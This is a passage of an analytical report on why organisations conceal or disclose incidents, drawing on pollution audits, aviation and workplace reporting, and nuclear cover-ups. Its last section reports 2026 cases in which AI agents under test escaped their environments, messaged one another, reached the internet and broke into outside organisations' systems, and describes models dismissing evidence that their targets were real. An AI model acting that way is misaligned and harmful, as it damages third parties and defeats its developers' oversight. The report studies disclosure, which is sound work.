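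The evidence on Uber is better because prosecutors obtained internal messages and witnesses testified under oath. The messages and testimony show efforts to hide the theft of customer data from the FTC and the public, but contain nothing about the fate of other ride-hailing companies. Uber's managers had no reason to worry about those companies, because a data breach was never likely to shut down ride-hailing. The breach also came before Uber's fatal crash in Tempe.

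A fair test of whether managers conceal incidents to protect their industry requires an incident serious enough to endanger the industry and a good record of what managers said to each other about it. The public record on Tesla and TuSimple contains few such conversations. Of the companies examined so far, only Cruise meets both conditions, and its managers worried mainly about their own company.

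## Experiments and reforms that changed how much was reported

Enforcement cases show how companies got caught, but not whether a different rule would have made them report honestly. The best way to find out is to change the rule for randomly chosen firms and keep it for the rest, as economists did with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors had apparently stopped taking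 measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran for two years. About half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made these changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the auditors reported.
- They sent independent engineers to remeasure a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
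- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The engineers also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

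The reform cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from recruiting better auditors. Average pollution at plants under the new system also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

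Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when the plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when it was only slightly over.

Every reformed plant got all the changes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realized someone might check there too. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, for instance, those known for leniency would keep attracting clients despite the checks.

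Around 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the reform did not significantly change that share. Under the old system, the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to file.

The method would also need changes before a regulator could use it for incidents. An engineer can measure a factory's chimney again ten days later, but a crash can't be repeated, so a regulator would have to check a random sample of the original data, such as vehicle logs. It would also need a way to stop companies from deleting or altering the data first. The experiment also did not test the effect of a sector-wide loss, because each plant mainly risked its own closure.

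### Protecting the people who report

In Denmark, people who reported aviation incidents lost protection in 1997, when the country's freedom-of-information law forced the aviation authority to release the contents of their reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by an official at the authority (Christensen, 2007).

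Parliament then unanimously changed the law, effective August 2001. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and airports now had to report incidents, but the authorities could not use a report to punish the person who filed it. This immunity applied only to reports filed within 72 hours, and did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. Revealing who had filed a report became an offense, and the public received only anonymized summaries.

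In the first year of Denmark's non-punitive reporting system, air traffic controllers filed 980 reports, up from 15 the year before, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). Reports on flight operations, which mostly come from pilots, rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference. The increase lasted, with the aviation authority receiving 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and averaging about 3,700 a year by early 2007.

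It is hard to say how much of this increase came from immunity, because the law also made reporting compulsory and confidential, and the country's air traffic control company set up an investigation department that told controllers what it had learned from their reports. The drop after 1997 is easier to interpret because the main change was the loss of confidentiality. But some operators may have stopped reporting in protest, and the accident investigators stopped sending the authority extra information.

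Confidentiality may reduce the threat of sector-wide loss, which immunity can't. In the earlier model, waiving a firm's penalties hardly encouraged it to report if it mainly feared a public reaction against the whole industry. That reaction is less likely if the public never sees the individual report. But outsiders then can't check the report, as with Tesla's redacted crash narratives. Danish investigators, by contrast, could compare a controller's account with radar and voice recordings.

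The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA, offers more limited immunity. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation. But it waives the fine or license suspension if the person reported it to NASA within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years, and if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident.

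The immunity works somewhat like insurance. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude has a strong reason to report it if she suspects that a controller noticed. If she is sure nobody noticed, she gains little by reporting, though she also risks little. The system's two million reports show that many people trust it, but they don't show how many reports people would have filed without the immunity.

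Commentators often propose the FAA's voluntary reporting programs as a model for AI, according to Wei and Heim, who doubt that these programs would transfer easily. The FAA involved the industry early in the design, and it runs some of its other reporting programs with labor unions, which hardly exist at AI companies. Few companies joined the railway industry's version, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

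The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, gives aviation staff 72 hours to report listed kinds of incident and their employers another 72 hours to pass the reports on. Governments and employers generally may not punish people for honest mistakes they report, but this protection excludes willful misconduct and serious disregard of an obvious risk. Protection from employers matters because a mechanic may worry more about losing her job than about prosecution. The regulation took effect in every member state at once, and an earlier EU directive already required confidential, non-punitive reporting, so comparing reporting before and after the regulation would not cleanly show its effect.

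Protection may also fail if it depends on an official's discretion. In New Zealand, the aviation regulator tried to reserve punishment for recklessness, but the law still made carelessness an offense. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, the regulator believed this made many people hesitate to report.

### More accidents or more candor

A rise from 15 reports to 980 could in theory mean that Danish airspace had suddenly become much more dangerous. The number of reports depends on both the number of incidents and the share that people report:

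reports = incidents × share reported

Comparing severe incidents, which are hard to hide, with minor ones can help distinguish an increase in danger from an increase in willingness to report. If flying had become more dangerous, reports of both should have risen by a similar factor. Danish controllers' reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50, while their reports overall rose 65-fold. Most of the increase therefore probably came from greater willingness to report. The previous year's 15 reports all seem to have been about aircraft coming too close, so controllers had apparently reported nothing less serious.

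Comparing injury crashes with scrapes can help separate a rise in crashes from a rise in reporting. A hypothetical robotaxi company reports 10 injury crashes and 100 scrapes in one year. After the regulator introduces a safe harbor, the company reports 12 injury crashes and 300 scrapes for a year. If it reported every injury crash in both years, and scrapes rose by the same 20%, the rise in crashes would account for 120 of the scrapes. The other 180 would be scrapes the company would not have reported before the safe harbor.

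This estimate assumes that the true ratio of scrapes to injury crashes stayed the same. If new braking software turned some injury crashes into scrapes, the company would appear more candid than it was. The method also fails if companies hide severe incidents. In that case, a safe harbor that encouraged companies to report them would make the roads look more dangerous.

Independent measurements are a better way to judge a reform than reported figures. In Gujarat, auditors' readings were higher at the reformed plants than at the others, although actual pollution at those plants was lower by the end of the experiment. A regulator that saw only the audits would have concluded that the reform had made pollution worse.

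Danish reports of private aircraft wrongly entering runways are harder to interpret. They rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, after a safety campaign, and then fell to 9 by 2006. The campaign may first have taught pilots to recognize and report the problem, and then to avoid it. Total reports did not collapse, so a general loss of candor is less likely, but private pilots may still have tired of reporting.

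Researchers can also measure the harm that reporting should prevent, rather than the number of reports. Wei and Heim cite work by Kesari (2023) on US laws that make companies disclose data breaches. Requiring companies to notify the state's attorney general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. In states that closed a loophole that exempted encrypted data even when its key was also stolen, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. More disclosure alone would not reduce complaints, so the laws probably made companies more careful or helped customers protect themselves.

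### Workplace injuries

Before 2015, US employers had to tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) about deaths at work and incidents that put at least three workers in hospital. Since January 2015, they have also had to report, within 24 hours, any work injury that leads to an amputation, the loss of an eye or the hospitalization of even one worker. Employers filed 10,388 reports under the new rule in its first year (Michaels, 2016, *Year One of OSHA's Severe Injury Reporting Program*). Michaels, who ran the agency, wrote that without these reports it would never have learned of most of the hazards it then inspected.

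But he also estimated that employers had failed to report perhaps half or more of their severe injuries. Massachusetts health officials used workers' compensation claims to identify 120 of the most serious amputations and found that employers had reported only 38, or 32% (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, *OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury*, 2018). In Michigan, Reilly, Wang and Rosenman matched employers' reports with the records of 134 hospitals (*Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, 2022). CDC's *Nonfatal Occupational Injury Surveillance Data* describes a marked undercount in the state.

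Employers couldn't easily hide a lost finger from the worker, the hospital or the insurer, but they could keep it from OSHA because the agency did not routinely receive the hospital's or the insurer's records. Many people can therefore know about an incident that the regulator is unlikely to detect.

Many small employers apparently did not know about the rule. Michaels thought others had decided that hiding an injury would cost them little. The standard penalty was at first only $1,000, though OSHA soon raised it to $5,000, or up to $7,000 if a local director thought it necessary. Reporting could also lead to an inspection. OSHA inspected about a third of the employers that reported an injury and 58% of those that reported an amputation.

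Suppose each report costs a firm an average of $7,000 for an inspection and the resulting repairs. With a $1,000 penalty for concealment, the earlier model predicts that the firm will report only if it thinks the chance of discovery is at least 88%. Raising the penalty to $7,000 lowers that threshold to 50%, but a small firm may still think discovery is less likely than that.

OSHA also often failed to penalize late reporting. The Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General examined 21 deaths and severe injuries that employers had reported between two and 47 days after the event, and found that OSHA should have issued a penalty in 17 of them. The office recommended citing every employer that reports late, which could discourage employers that have missed the deadline from reporting at all. NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla might have the same effect.

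In 62% of cases in the first year, OSHA asked the employer to investigate the injury and propose a remedy, instead of sending an inspector. This made reporting less burdensome for employers, but perhaps also made workplaces less safe. In an estimated 87% of these investigations, OSHA either had not justified leaving the investigation to the employer or had closed the case without enough evidence that the employer had fixed the hazard.

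Reported severe injuries peaked at 11,156 in 2018, and the number was 9,034 in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *OSHA Severe Injury Reports*. This could mean that workplaces became safer or that employers reported a smaller share of injuries. A national version of the Massachusetts comparison could help show which, but OSHA officials told the auditors that compensation data were not readily available in every state.

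Compliance was also low for reports that were unlikely to bring an inspector. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) estimated that employers had failed to file summary injury data for more than half of the establishments required to provide them. Ignorance or neglect therefore probably explains some of the missing injury reports.

### Honda's fines and pressure on railroad workers

In January 2015, NHTSA fined Honda $70 million for leaving information out of the quarterly reports that help the agency spot defects. Half the fine was for failing to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over about 11 years, and the rest was for omitting warranty claims and similar records. Honda blamed data-entry and programming errors and said it had read the reporting requirements too narrowly. But it had learned of a problem years before it commissioned an outside audit in 2014.

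The $35 million penalty for the missing claims was the legal maximum at the time, but it comes to only about $20,000 per claim. The people who made the claims had no reason to keep them secret, but they could not know whether Honda had passed them on.

In December 2015, NHTSA also fined Fiat Chrysler $70 million for similar failures, which emerged after the agency noticed a discrepancy in the company's data. Two large carmakers had therefore been able to file incomplete reports for years. If nobody compares the reports with the underlying claims, even a large fine may seem unlikely to companies. Fiat Chrysler's failures began long before Honda's fine, so they can't show whether that fine deterred anyone.

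Since 1997, the Federal Railroad Administration has tried to prevent underreporting within railroads by requiring each one to adopt a written internal control plan. The plan must prohibit harassment or intimidation intended to stop workers from reporting an injury or getting treatment, set up a complaints procedure, and provide for disciplining managers who break the policy. Each railroad must also audit its own reporting at least once a year.

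This rule addresses a cause of underreporting that a fine on the company may miss. A supervisor whose bonus depends on a low injury count has a reason to silence an injured worker, even if the railroad would be better off reporting the injury. The same problem exists in other industries. OSHA inspected employers' injury records between 2009 and 2012 and found violations at nearly half the facilities. In interviews, the most important causes of underreporting were workers' fear of reprisal and employers' disciplinary programs. According to Michaels, some employers had offered prizes for not reporting injuries.

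There is little evidence on how well the railroad rule worked. The rule relies on railroads to write their own plans and audit themselves. In 2007, Congress gave railroad workers stronger legal protection against retaliation for reporting injuries, which suggests that the plans had not solved the problem.

### Comparing nine industries

Wei and Heim looked for common practices in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared features such as who reports, who receives the reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. Because they chose industries with well-developed systems, mostly in the United States, their comparison can suggest which designs are practical but can't show which ones cause people to report.

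In most of these industries, regulators run the compulsory systems, while agencies without enforcement powers, such as NASA, tend to run the voluntary ones. This separation may also avoid a conflict of interest, because a regulator may not want to collect reports that make it look bad.

Voluntary systems do not replace compulsory ones. By one estimate, manufacturers with a legal duty to report supply 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US database of problems with drugs and medical devices. Promises of anonymity also have limits, because some people still fear exposure and investigators may be unable to ask an anonymous reporter questions.

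Several industries collect reports from more than one source. A study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft estimated that 91% reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff filed 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that others had already filed. In an emergency-room study, healthcare providers identified the most incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers found some that providers had not reported.

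A second reporter can expose concealment, as happened in one workplace safety case. A staffing agency told OSHA that a temporary worker had lost a finger at a factory, which had no control over what the agency reported. When inspectors arrived, the manufacturer had closed the interior doors, parked forklifts in front of them, turned off the lights and told workers to be quiet. The doors hid a production line with exposed machinery that could have injured others.

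Adding reporting requirements does not necessarily bring in new sources of information. The United States has at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, spread across 22 agencies, and some duplicate each other. This makes the data harder to combine and may discourage companies from reporting, without adding sources who know anything the company doesn't.

### Ranking the design features

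The table ranks four features by how strong the evidence is that they increase truthful reporting, not by how much they increase it.

| Feature | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | Randomized trial in Gujarat: about 80% fewer false readings | Combined with changes to auditors' pay and assignment; did not reduce missing reports |
| Protection for the individual reporter | Danish reports halved after forced disclosure and rose sharply after the 2001 law | No comparison group; several changes at once |
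| Several reporters per event | Extra sources found more aircraft collisions and hospital incidents | No test of what happens when the number of reporters changes |
| Penalties alone | Many employers did not report severe injuries despite possible fines | Fines were small and enforcement was inconsistent |

The evidence is strongest for independent checks because the researchers chose plants at random and measured the true figures directly. The evidence for protecting reporters is weaker, but reporting fell when Denmark removed protection and rose when it added protection. The data-breach research provides good evidence for precise definitions, probably better than the evidence for having several reporters, though it measures complaints rather than the honesty of reports.

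NHTSA's 2025 decision to accept one report per crash in most cases could provide a better test of the value of having several companies report the same crash. Researchers could compare crash narratives with police files or video to see whether the narratives omitted more facts after the change. They would have to include only crashes that companies had to report under both versions of the order, because the agency raised some reporting thresholds at the same time.

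Penalties rank last partly because nobody has tested large, reliable ones on their own, but the other features may not work without them. The Danish law made it an offense not to report, and the dirtiest plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution under a regulator that could cut off their electricity.

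## Concealment and peer policing in nuclear power

People in and around the nuclear industry have long believed that one bad accident could end it. At a 2009 hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, *Three Mile Island Looking Back on 30 Years of Lessons Learned*, Senator Tom Carper said that "broad support for the nuclear industry will vanish if another nuclear accident occurs". American utilities responded to that risk by inspecting one another. In Japan, where the public was also wary of nuclear power, two operators hid evidence from the government.

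### How American utilities police each other

Before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, nuclear utilities had little to do with each other's safety. A presidential commission then told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter government standards. Two months later, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews, describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and credits INPO with much of the improvement that followed.

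The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, INPO inspected every nuclear site every two years. A team of about 20 people, a third of them borrowed from other utilities for that visit, spent two weeks on the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two on its report. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and checked how well the plant found and fixed its own faults.

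INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. About 40% of plants got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Utilities insure damage to their own plants through a company they own jointly, which sees the grades and charges less for plants with better ones. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its coverage. INPO can also suspend a member that ignores its findings, but had never needed to, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

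The public does not see the grades. When INPO passes on a lesson from one plant to the others, it removes the plant's name. It argues that staff would not speak frankly if outsiders could read its reports.

In the earlier model, this arrangement weakens the incentive to conceal in two ways. Inspectors from other companies raise the chance that someone will discover a problem (p), and a report that only peers read is unlikely to set off a public backlash (q). The utilities also agreed to the inspections before they knew whose plant would have the next problem. But the arrangement encourages candor only within the industry.

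Federal rules first issued in 1983 require plants to notify the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of significant events immediately and follow up with a detailed report, now due within 60 days. The NRC publishes these reports unless they contain sensitive security information, according to its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Managers can't use INPO's confidentiality to hide a reportable violation, because if INPO learns of one that the utility hasn't reported, it first tells the utility's managers and then makes sure that the NRC finds out.

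INPO's best-known intervention also depended on the regulator. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections. It could embarrass the plant's owner but had no power to revoke the owner's license, and the plant kept running for more than two years, until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987. An industry panel that INPO had convened then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

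### Did peer policing make plants safer?

In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63% of its maximum output. By 2007, most reactors had none in a typical year, and the median output was above 91% of the maximum. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven. These are INPO's own figures, but the fall in emergency shutdowns is probably real, because a plant can't easily hide a shutdown from grid operators or the NRC.

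It is harder to tell whether plants became more candid. By 2007, they were sending INPO more than 2,000 reports a year on their operating experience, or 30 to 40 per plant. One plant reported damage to a cylinder in an emergency generator, which let other plants check their own generators before any failed. But INPO gives no comparable figure for earlier years, and nobody knows how many faults plants did not report.

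INPO may not have caused all of the safety gains. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities had a financial reason to reduce emergency shutdowns, since a plant with fewer of them sells more electricity. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to the stricter enforcement that followed the accident and to antinuclear protesters, who taught themselves enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. Every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so researchers have no comparison group. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

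### The hole at Davis-Besse

On March 5, 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found, by chance, a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked out and eaten through more than six inches of steel. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the reactor's pressure, and it was not designed to do so.

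In 1993, the industry and the NRC considered this danger and agreed that plants would notice a leak before the acid did much damage, according to the NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. In 2000, the NRC's inspector at Davis-Besse saw a photograph of rust and boric acid on the lid, but the plant kept running. In 2001, after similar plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its planned refueling at the end of March. The NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until February 16, according to NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power.

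The plant stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information while arguing for the delay, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

Davis-Besse had a resident inspector, an independent regulator, mandatory event reports and regular INPO visits, and none of them had caught the corrosion. The NRC's inspector general found that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had influenced the decision to let the plant keep running. But NRC pressure did bring the inspection forward by about six weeks, and the false statements came to light within months.

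FirstEnergy's motive seems to have been commercial, since an early shutdown would have cost it weeks of electricity sales. Its employees misled the regulator even though an accident would have hurt every nuclear utility. INPO called the case a "defining moment" and sent recommendations to every American plant. An NRC task force made another 51 recommendations, and NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* reports that senior managers endorsed all but two.

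### The Monju video

Monju was Japan's prototype fast-breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium as it runs. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which burns on contact with air. On December 8, 1995, about 640 kilograms of sodium leaked from a pipe and started a fire, but no radiation escaped. The Japan Times' *Monju touts safety campaign in restart bid* (2000) recounts how the operator, the government-controlled Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation, tried to cover up the extent of the damage.

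Staff took an hour to notify the authorities of the leak. According to WISE, an antinuclear group, the operator then edited video of the damage and withheld footage from both the press and the government agency investigating the accident. Global Voices' *Japan* (2008) adds that the operator at first denied that a video existed. But the operator could not control the evidence for long, because officials from the local prefecture entered the damaged room on December 11. By January, the operator was investigating its own staff over the delay and the video, and the official leading that investigation then took his own life.

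Monju did not run again for almost 15 years, and in December 2016 the government decided to decommission it. The leak alone would have required a long shutdown, so it is unclear how much the cover-up contributed. The operator had good reason to fear the public's reaction, because local opposition had already helped delay the reactor's construction. But it had no domestic rivals with similar reactors, so it was protecting a national program more than an industry of competing firms.

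### Tokyo Electric's inspection records

Tokyo Electric Power (Tepco), Japan's largest utility, kept its secret for much longer. In July 2000, an engineer who had inspected its reactors for a General Electric subsidiary wrote to the government under his real name. He said Tepco had falsified reports about cracks at its Fukushima No. 1 plant in the shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core.

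Regulators asked Tepco about the claim the next day, and within hours Tepco said it could not confirm any problem. An inspection that September found nothing. According to some sources cited in Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement*, Tepco had destroyed the inspection records and repaired the equipment. Regulators stayed in touch with the engineer, who gave them a second lead.

His letter was the first since Japan passed a law to protect people who reported wrongdoing at nuclear plants, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But regulators gave his name to Tepco, contrary to government policy, The Japan Times reported in *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002). The government had been saying that it gave priority to protecting his identity.

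The scandal became public at the end of August 2002, more than two years after the letter. Tepco admitted to falsifying 29 safety reports, some from the late 1980s, and its president resigned, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector*. The falsification affected 13 of Tepco's 17 reactors. Regulators said the cracks posed no immediate danger, but according to an article republished by NIRS, they relied on Tepco's own calculations.

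In 2003, all 17 of Tepco's reactors were out of service at the same time for inspections and repairs. One had faced a one-year suspension because staff secretly pumped in air to pass a leak test, and local residents' anger threatened to delay two new reactors, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension* (2002).

The government also ordered every nuclear utility to inspect its own plants. Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* reported that by late September, other utilities had admitted concealing cracks. Tepco had still not confessed to everything. In 2007, it admitted to nearly 200 falsifications between 1977 and 2002, according to the newspaper Dawn. The oldest had stayed secret for 30 years. The company was likely to escape punishment because the three-year limit for prosecution had passed.

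American reactors of the same basic type also developed cracks in the early 1990s. Utilities lost electricity sales as a result, according to INPO, and the industry set up a joint project to inspect and repair the cracks. No shutdown comparable to that of Tepco's whole fleet followed. The American companies handled the problem openly, while Tepco hid a similar one. This rare comparison suggests that the cover-up did far more damage than the cracks, though it is imperfect because the two countries had different rules and public attitudes.

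Tepco may have risked such a damaging cover-up partly because discovery seemed unlikely, and some of these secrets did last for decades.

### What the Japanese operators feared

Most of Tepco's falsifications were reportedly meant to get it through government inspections easily. The company's next president, Tsunehisa Katsumata, said its engineers had come to believe that they did not have to report faults that posed no immediate danger. That belief was tempting because, until 2003, Japanese rules had no standard for how much cracking was acceptable in a working reactor, so even a harmless crack could mean a long shutdown.

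Tepco's clearest admission that it feared public reaction came in 2012, after the Fukushima disaster. An internal task force said the company had worried that new protection against severe accidents would alarm local residents and help the antinuclear movement. Improving a plant would have implied that it had not been safe enough before. The same worry could have discouraged managers from reporting cracks, but the admission concerned safety measures, not incident reports, and does not establish that it did.

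### Why the two countries differed

Four features of the two systems can be checked against the record.

| Feature | United States | Japan during most of the falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors based at plants | Since the late 1970s | Site-based safety inspectors introduced in 2000 |
| Compulsory event reports | Broad federal rules since 1983; most reports published | Unclear duty to report findings from a utility's own inspections |
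| Regulator separate from promotion of nuclear power | Since 1975 | No; one ministry did both |
| Legal protection for insiders | Since 1978 | None specific to nuclear plants until about 2000 |

The ministry's double role probably mattered a good deal in the Tepco case. The officials who received the engineer's letter worked for a ministry that wanted nuclear power to expand, so a scandal would have harmed its policy. The newspaper Yomiuri reported that the ministry had conspired with Tepco to hide the information, according to *TEPCO, Credibility, and the Japanese Crisis*. In the United States, the NRC was at least prepared to order Davis-Besse to close.

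The engineer's treatment also weakened the new legal protection, because an employee who read that regulators had passed an informant's name to the target of his complaint would have had little reason to trust the regulators. It is hard to say how much resident inspectors helped, since the one at Davis-Besse saw a warning sign but the plant kept running.

Peer review alone does not explain the difference. Tepco belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which also organizes peer reviews, for more than a decade before the scandal, yet the falsification continued. INPO had stronger tools, including grades that it shared with rival executives and that an insurer acted on.

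The American and Japanese industries differed in other ways too. American utilities founded INPO after the widely publicized partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, when they could no longer deny the danger. Japan had no comparable accident at a commercial power reactor before 2002, so its utilities still had a reputation for safety to protect. Japan also lacked a standard for which cracks were acceptable in an operating reactor, which gave its engineers a reason to hide faults that Americans could report while keeping the reactor running. And some American utilities may have hidden faults that nobody discovered, in which case the difference between the two countries was smaller than it appears.

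Two countries and three exposed cover-ups are too few to separate these explanations, but the American system may soon provide another test. In 2025, an executive order directed the NRC to revise its oversight of reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens", according to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. If the NRC inspects less and INPO's methods stay the same, any change in how much plants report could help show how far peer policing depends on the regulator.

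## What frontier AI developers disclosed in 2026

Evidence on how frontier AI developers handle incidents covers only a few months of 2026. During that time, several developers learned that AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) had got out of test environments and into the systems of outside organizations. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that the United States has no broad rule requiring developers to disclose such behavior before it causes concrete harm. The companies therefore mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

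### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face caught the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

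In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates its own discovery to July 20. An alert on July 19 had led staff to a hacking test, and they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. When they asked Hugging Face about the credentials, it had already replaced two of them and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that OpenAI models were probably involved, and told the public the next day.

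Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* measures the delay from the attack, but OpenAI told Hugging Face less than a day after discovering it. The ten-day figure mainly reflects poor monitoring, and the shorter one is a better measure of OpenAI's willingness to disclose. By then, however, Hugging Face already held evidence pointing to OpenAI, so the chance of discovery in the earlier model was close to 1 and OpenAI had little to gain from silence.

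It is also debatable when OpenAI first knew what its agents were doing. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal server. It took the server offline, told the software's maker about the flaw, and resumed testing on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

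The public learned of these warnings only from the August 26 report. A rule that covered near misses might have led to a report in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI released the details in stages. OpenAI (2026) described its first statement as "preliminary findings", shared to help other companies defend themselves. A week later it added that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted these updates with the victim's much fuller account. Fortune (2026) reported that when AI executives pressed for more, OpenAI said it would publish a report once its review was complete. The 37-page report appeared 36 days after the first statement.

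On the same day, the evaluator METR and the safety research group Redwood Research published a 91-page inquiry. Three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)).

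OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. Fortune (2026) gives the period covered as July 7 to 13, while Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives June 26 to July 13. Both periods exclude July 19, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that groups that run such inquiries have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access. This dependence is a real weakness, though this inquiry made the incident look much worse than OpenAI's first statements had.

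### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on July 23 and searched 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. In the most serious one, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27. When it published its account on July 30, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

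In August, while gathering records for an inquiry by METR, Anthropic found a batch of test runs that its earlier search had missed. These runs contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9, after searching about 481 million records and finding nothing else as severe.

In September, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July account, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment (an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. Anthropic now concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed evidence that the targets were real. METR's agreement with Anthropic lasts eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information.

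All four incidents happened in tests built by the same contractor, Irregular. The firm said it notified all "relevant labs" in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Meta was one of the developers whose models had broken into real systems during the tests, and CNN reported its case in August.

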